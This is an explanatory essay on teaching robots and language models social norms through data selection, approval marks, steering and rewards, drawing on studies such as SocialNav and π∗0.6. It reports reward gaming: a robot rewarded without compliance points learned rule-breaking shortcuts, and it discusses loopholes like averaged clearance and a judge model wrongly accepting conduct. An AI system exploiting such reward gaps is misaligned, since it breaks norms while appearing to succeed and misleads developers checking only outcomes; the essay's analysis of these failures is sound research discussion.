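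Selection means deciding whether to keep or drop each clip, then training as usual. Tesla did something similar when it graded its customers' driving. Selection deliberately makes approved conduct more common in the training data than it is in real life, whereas weighting clips by their chance of being recorded is meant to restore real-life frequencies.

Graders' mistakes matter most when violations are common in the footage. Of the earlier 1,000 clips from shop counters, 544 show a violation such as cutting the line. If graders catch 90% of the violations and wrongly drop 5% of the orderly clips, about 54 violations and 433 orderly clips remain, so 11% of the remaining clips show a violation. To reduce that to 1%, the graders would have to catch more than 99% of the violations. If only 1% of the original clips had shown violations, the same graders would have reduced that share to about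 0.1%.

Grading is also slow. A person watching 2,000 hours of video a year would need 500 years to get through the million hours that V-JEPA 2 trained on, so developers would have to grade only a small part of such a collection or leave most of the grading to software.

Robot research gives some support for selection. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes software that removed erratic and unreliable demonstrations before the developers fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model on the rest. This filtering improved the model's performance, which suggests that its extensive pretraining had not made it immune to poor examples.

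Dropping failures isn't enough to get good examples either. *RoboPrompt* (2026) started with successful runs and compared policies trained on 20 chosen at random with policies trained on 20 that software had picked for smooth movement in line with what people intended. The policies trained on random runs moved more jerkily and got less far with all three tasks. Both studies are about skill, but a model that copies clumsy movements along with good ones would presumably copy rude conduct too.

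Selection can reduce a model's general ability. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with text, compared five ways of making small language models produce less offensive language, less personal information and tidier code. Dropping documents that scored badly on these measures was the best or second-best method at reducing the unwanted output, but in two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

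### What selection throws away

A policy also has to learn how to recover from mistakes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, warn that a robot trained only on ideal walking routes may be unable to recover from a small deviation. They therefore added simulated routes on which the robot starts to one side of the proper route, facing 45 to 90 degrees away from where it should go, and rejoins the route about 5 meters ahead.

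Dropping clips that show bad behavior can also remove examples of people correcting social mistakes. Suppose a woman cuts the line at an ice-cream stand because she hasn't noticed it, then apologizes and walks to the back. If graders drop the clip because she cut the line, they also drop the apology. A robot trained on the remaining clips might never have seen how to correct such a mistake, and it will eventually make one. Graders could avoid this by judging each moment separately and keeping the second half of the clip, but that takes more work.

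Selection can also remove what a model needs to recognize a violation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of cleaned-up web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, so that these posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried to make each model less toxic by *steering* it, which means finding the directions in its internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushing the activity away from them while the model writes.

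The table shows how toxic the models' output was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The offensive posts made the model worse without steering, as expected from predictive training, but much better with it. Simple classifiers could also separate toxic from harmless text more accurately using the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan. This is probably because a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering can reduce toxicity without changing much else.

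Strong steering noticeably damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text. But weak steering of the model that had seen 4chan gave less toxic output than strong steering of the clean model, and did less damage. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text.

Dropping bad examples is therefore safer if developers use the predictor as it is, but keeping some may help if they plan to correct its behavior afterward. It is uncertain how far this applies to video, where misconduct is often harder to recognize than offensive words are in text.

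### Marking conduct and asking for the approved kind

Developers can keep all the footage and attach a mark to each action. The policy then becomes

π(a | o, m)

the probability of action a, given the situation o and a mark m, which is either "approved" or "disapproved". During training, the mark shows how somebody judged the action. At run time, the developers set m to "approved" and the policy produces the actions that went with that mark.

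Bayes' rule shows what this does to the probabilities:

π(a | o, approved) = π(a | o) × P(approved | a, o) / P(approved | o)

The policy weights how common an action is by how often people approved of it. If 54.4% of the clips from shop counters show a violation and every violation is marked "disapproved", the chance of a violation drops to zero. If the marks contain the same mistakes as the graders' decisions above, it drops to 11%, as it did with selection. In theory the two methods produce the same behavior, because the actions marked "approved" are the ones that selection would have kept. But a model trained with marks also learns from the rest of the footage how people move, what violations look like and how others respond to them.

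Korbak's team used this method in the same text experiment. Software scored each sentence and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. After training, the model generated text following a "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training, and the model lost little general ability. Marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents, and using markers throughout training worked better than introducing them near the end.

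In these results, the same software supplied the marks and scored the output, so a kind of insult it failed to recognize would have gone unnoticed in both. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would bring out the unwanted text, it was still finding worse ones after ten rounds. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, two versions of marking cut toxicity from 41.4 to about 20 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on another.

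### Robots that train on marked failures

Developers now use marks to train robots on good and bad attempts together. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. Its training works roughly as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
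2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
3. If an action improves the robot's prospects enough, software attaches the words "Advantage: positive" to it, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". An operator's corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy trains on all of the attempts with their marks. At run time, the robot gets the words "Advantage: positive".

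In one experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which an earlier version often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. In another laundry test, a method that gives poor attempts little or no weight, which is close to selection, produced a much slower robot than the researchers' own method.

Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7*, uses more detailed marks (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). People rated the quality of each run from 1 to 5 and marked where the robot made mistakes. When the model is in use, it gets the instructions "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false". A version trained without these marks did worse on every task in the comparison, and so did a version trained without recordings of earlier models' attempts. But those recordings included excellent runs by specialized models as well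 as failures, so the comparison doesn't show that the failures themselves helped.

A request at run time can also override a strong habit in the data. The training examples for clearing tables always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the model did much better than its predecessors. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to do something less common than what people usually do. It also means the robot was better at following a request that most restaurant owners would object to, since the reverse involved throwing away the dishes.

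A mark for success doesn't show whether people approve of how the robot succeeded. In the scoring that Amin and colleagues used, the robot loses a point for every time step until it finishes, and many more if it fails. A robot that learned to buy ice cream this way would lose points for time spent in line, so cutting the line would get an "Advantage: positive" mark unless somebody also judged how the robot treated the other customers.

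Separate marks could help where different kinds of approval conflict. A rolling stop at an empty intersection may please the passenger and break the law, and a single mark can't record both. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) describes a policy that lets users set several aspects of quality separately. The developers extended the policy's range by relabeling the robot's own runs, without more human annotation. This presumably works for qualities that software can measure, such as speed, but it's harder for software to measure whether the people in line minded.

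Marking fails when the footage shows no approved behavior for a situation. If every clip filmed at the edge of a roof shows someone jumping off, the model has no example of approved behavior there and has to infer it from clips filmed elsewhere. Marking also teaches the model both approved and disapproved behavior, so anyone who can change the mark can make the model produce the disapproved kind.

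### A robot that learned to walk from web video

In *CityWalker* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues tried to teach a robot the norms of city walking without selecting or marking conduct. They collected more than 2,000 hours of walking and driving videos from the web, which they expected to show people obeying traffic signals and moving properly among pedestrians. Software estimated how the camera moved from frame to frame, and a policy learned to imitate that movement. They then fine-tuned the policy on 6 hours of recordings from a robot dog that people had steered by remote control.

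Web video helped the robot dog find its way around a city. It reached its destination in 77.3% of trials on real streets, compared with 57.1% for the best competing system.

The researchers didn't measure whether the model learned to obey signals. Their main test on recorded routes compared the direction the model predicted with the direction the robot had taken. A robot waiting at a red light isn't going in any direction, so the test is least informative when obeying the signal matters. They reported results for road crossings separately, but counted as a crossing any moment when software detected a traffic light, whatever its color.

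### Labels and rewards in SocialNav

Guo's team, most of whom work for Alibaba's map service Amap, combined web video with explicit information about where people may walk. Their training data included:

- 2.0 million routes reconstructed from web videos of people exploring cities
- 1.7 million routes from simulated places
- 340,000 routes from real robots
- 1.2 million first-person images in which annotators had outlined the areas where pedestrians may walk, such as sidewalks, crosswalks and plazas

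A vision-language model learned to recognize the permitted areas, and a second part of the system used its internal activity to plan the robot's next few steps. After imitation learning, the robot practiced in a simulated city and received a reward for each planned path. The main part of the reward was

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−(d − d_expert) / 0.5))

where d is the path's average distance, in meters, from the nearest place where walking isn't allowed, and d_expert is the same distance for an expert's path. Keeping as far away as the expert earns 1 point. Half a meter more earns 1.46 and half a meter less earns 0.54. The robot could also earn points for moving smoothly, making progress and staying close to the expert's path.

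The researchers tested the system on 180 simulated routes through parks, streets, offices and a campus it had never encountered. A run succeeded if the robot got within 3 meters of its goal with fewer than three collisions. *Distance compliance* is the share of the distance the robot covered on permitted ground, but a failed run scores zero even if the robot stayed on permitted ground throughout. A robot can therefore improve its compliance score just by failing less often.

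Dividing compliance by success removes this effect and gives the compliant share of successful runs. Guo and colleagues don't report that share, so the last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Training | Success | Distance compliance | Compliant share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| Plus web video | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| Plus simulation | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
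| Plus norm data | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| Plus reward | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |
| Reward, but no norm data | 80.0% | 68.1% | 85% |
| Norm data and reward, but no points for keeping to permitted ground | 84.7% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CityWalker | 47.8% | 36.1% | 76% |

Web video raised the number of routes the robot completed from 117 to 138, but the share of distance it walked on permitted ground in successful runs fell from 89% to 82%. The drop could be explained by the newly completed routes being harder. If the robot walked the original 117 routes as carefully as before, it must have stayed on permitted ground for only about 42% of the distance in the 21 new ones. That is possible, but low enough to suggest that web video also made the robot less careful on some of the routes it could already complete.

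The effect of web video is hard to isolate by comparing SocialNav with other systems, because they differ in design as well as in training data. CityWalker's compliant share is 76%, lower than that of SocialNav trained on robot data alone. But three older systems that the researchers retrained only on robot data did worse still, at 61% to 72%.

Norm data raised compliance by 8.4 points, more than any other addition, while success rose by only 2.2. Besides the 1.2 million images outlined by annotators, this step added 825,000 explanations of navigation decisions written by another AI model and a million general questions and answers about images. The table therefore shows that adding information about norms helped, but not how much of the gain came from the outlined images. The earlier simulation step also relied on human judgment, because its routes followed walkways that people had marked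 as permitted.

The reward raised compliance only when combined with the norm data. Without that data, training with the reward lowered compliance from 69.8% to 68.1%. Guo's team argues that a robot has trouble finding acceptable routes by trial and error if it can't already recognize where people may walk.

Rewarding a robot for results can undo what it learned from norm labels. In one version, the robot practiced with rewards only for smoothness, progress and similarity to the expert, and none for keeping to permitted ground. Its compliance score fell from 78.2% before practice to 61.4% afterward because it learned to take shortcuts. Its success rate was almost unchanged, so developers who checked only whether the robot arrived would have missed the problem.

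### What the reward leaves out

SocialNav's reward and compliance score cover where the robot walks but not when. A crosswalk is permitted ground, so a robot that crosses on red gets full marks. So does a robot that walks to the front of a line on a sidewalk. The model can consider signals in its written reasoning, and in one example it gives a green pedestrian light as a reason to cross. But the scores don't measure how often it waits for a green light.

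In 60 real-world trials, the full system reached its goal 85% of the time, compared with 62.5% for CityWalker. At a street crossing, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. These figures also count arrivals, so they don't show whether the robot obeyed the signals.

The annotators' instructions are also lenient indoors, where any area without obstacles counts as permitted. They would allow a robot to walk behind a shop counter or into a staff room.

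Averaging creates another loophole. Suppose the expert's path through a narrowing plaza has an average clearance of 1.5 meters. A path with clearances of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 meters ends at the edge of a flower bed, but its average is 1.8 meters, so it earns more for clearance than the expert's. The points for staying close to the expert's path would partly offset this. A developer could close the loophole by scoring the smallest clearance instead of the average.

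Fixing such gaps means writing more rules. Guo's team acknowledges that the reward relies on handwritten rules and suggests having a vision-language model judge the robot's conduct instead. That could cover lines and signals without a separate rule for each. But the model would need to judge norms better than the models tested on EgoNormia did. Training would also reward the robot for finding any conduct that the model wrongly accepts.

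### How many labels, and whose approval

Nobody appears to have published a study that varies only the number of norm labels for a video-trained robot. Guo's team used either all of its norm data or none, so its results can't show whether 10,000 outlined images would have worked as well as 1.2 million.

Other experiments suggest that a small number of examples can have a large effect. Li's team needed 8,960 labeled texts for the classifiers that detected toxicity inside its language models, while the models had trained on more than 20 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Amin's team eliminated one laundry mistake with 1,200 attempts. But both cases involve a single, fairly clear standard, and a robot in a city needs many standards.

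Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) used far fewer examples in *SocialNav-MoE*, which is separate from Alibaba's similarly named project. They trained a small vision-language model to recommend a robot's next move using 265 labeled images, plus copies altered to show different lighting and weather. Part of the training rewarded the model for answers similar in meaning to the annotators'. On 60 test images, its answers scored 0.551 for similarity, compared with 0.376 for GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the training images.

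Some of that advantage may come from learning how the annotators phrase their answers. Similar wording is also a risky measure of conduct, since "turn left and pass the group slowly" and "turn right and pass the group slowly" differ by one word but send the robot in opposite directions, where it could hit people. The result shows that a model can learn from 265 images to give answers like the annotators', but not that a robot can learn good manners from them.

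If 100 people from a community judge whether some conduct is acceptable, the margin of error on the share who approve is about 10 percentage points. With that sample size, covering 50 kinds of conduct in 20 communities would take roughly 100,000 judgments, a twelfth of the number of images that Guo's team had outlined. Teaching a model to recognize each kind of conduct in all the situations where it occurs would be harder than collecting the judgments.

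SocialNav's annotators outlined only ground where both the law and common social norms allow walking. A lawn that everyone in town walks across is therefore excluded if a sign forbids walking on it. This is reasonable for a robot, which can easily go around. But the labels don't record whether the law or custom ruled a place out, so a developer can't later relax one and keep the other.

Pooling labels from different places can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the annotators come from a town where crossing on red is legal and accepted, and half from a town where it is neither. The annotators would mark about half of the clips of people crossing on red as "approved". A policy trained on these marks would learn a compromise that fits neither town, even if every annotator had judged correctly for their own town.

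Developers could avoid this by recording the community along with the mark, which gives

π(a | o, m, k)

where k is the town whose approval counts. The robot would then need to know which town it is in, and somebody would have to collect labels there. No published experiment seems to have trained the same robot on labels from two communities and checked whether its conduct changed to match. SocialNav's outlined images would be a good starting point, because a second group of annotators could outline the same images under their own rules.

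SocialNav's annotators also judged where *pedestrians* may walk. People happy to share a crowded sidewalk with other pedestrians might not want a robot dog on it, and no number of labels about pedestrians would reveal that.
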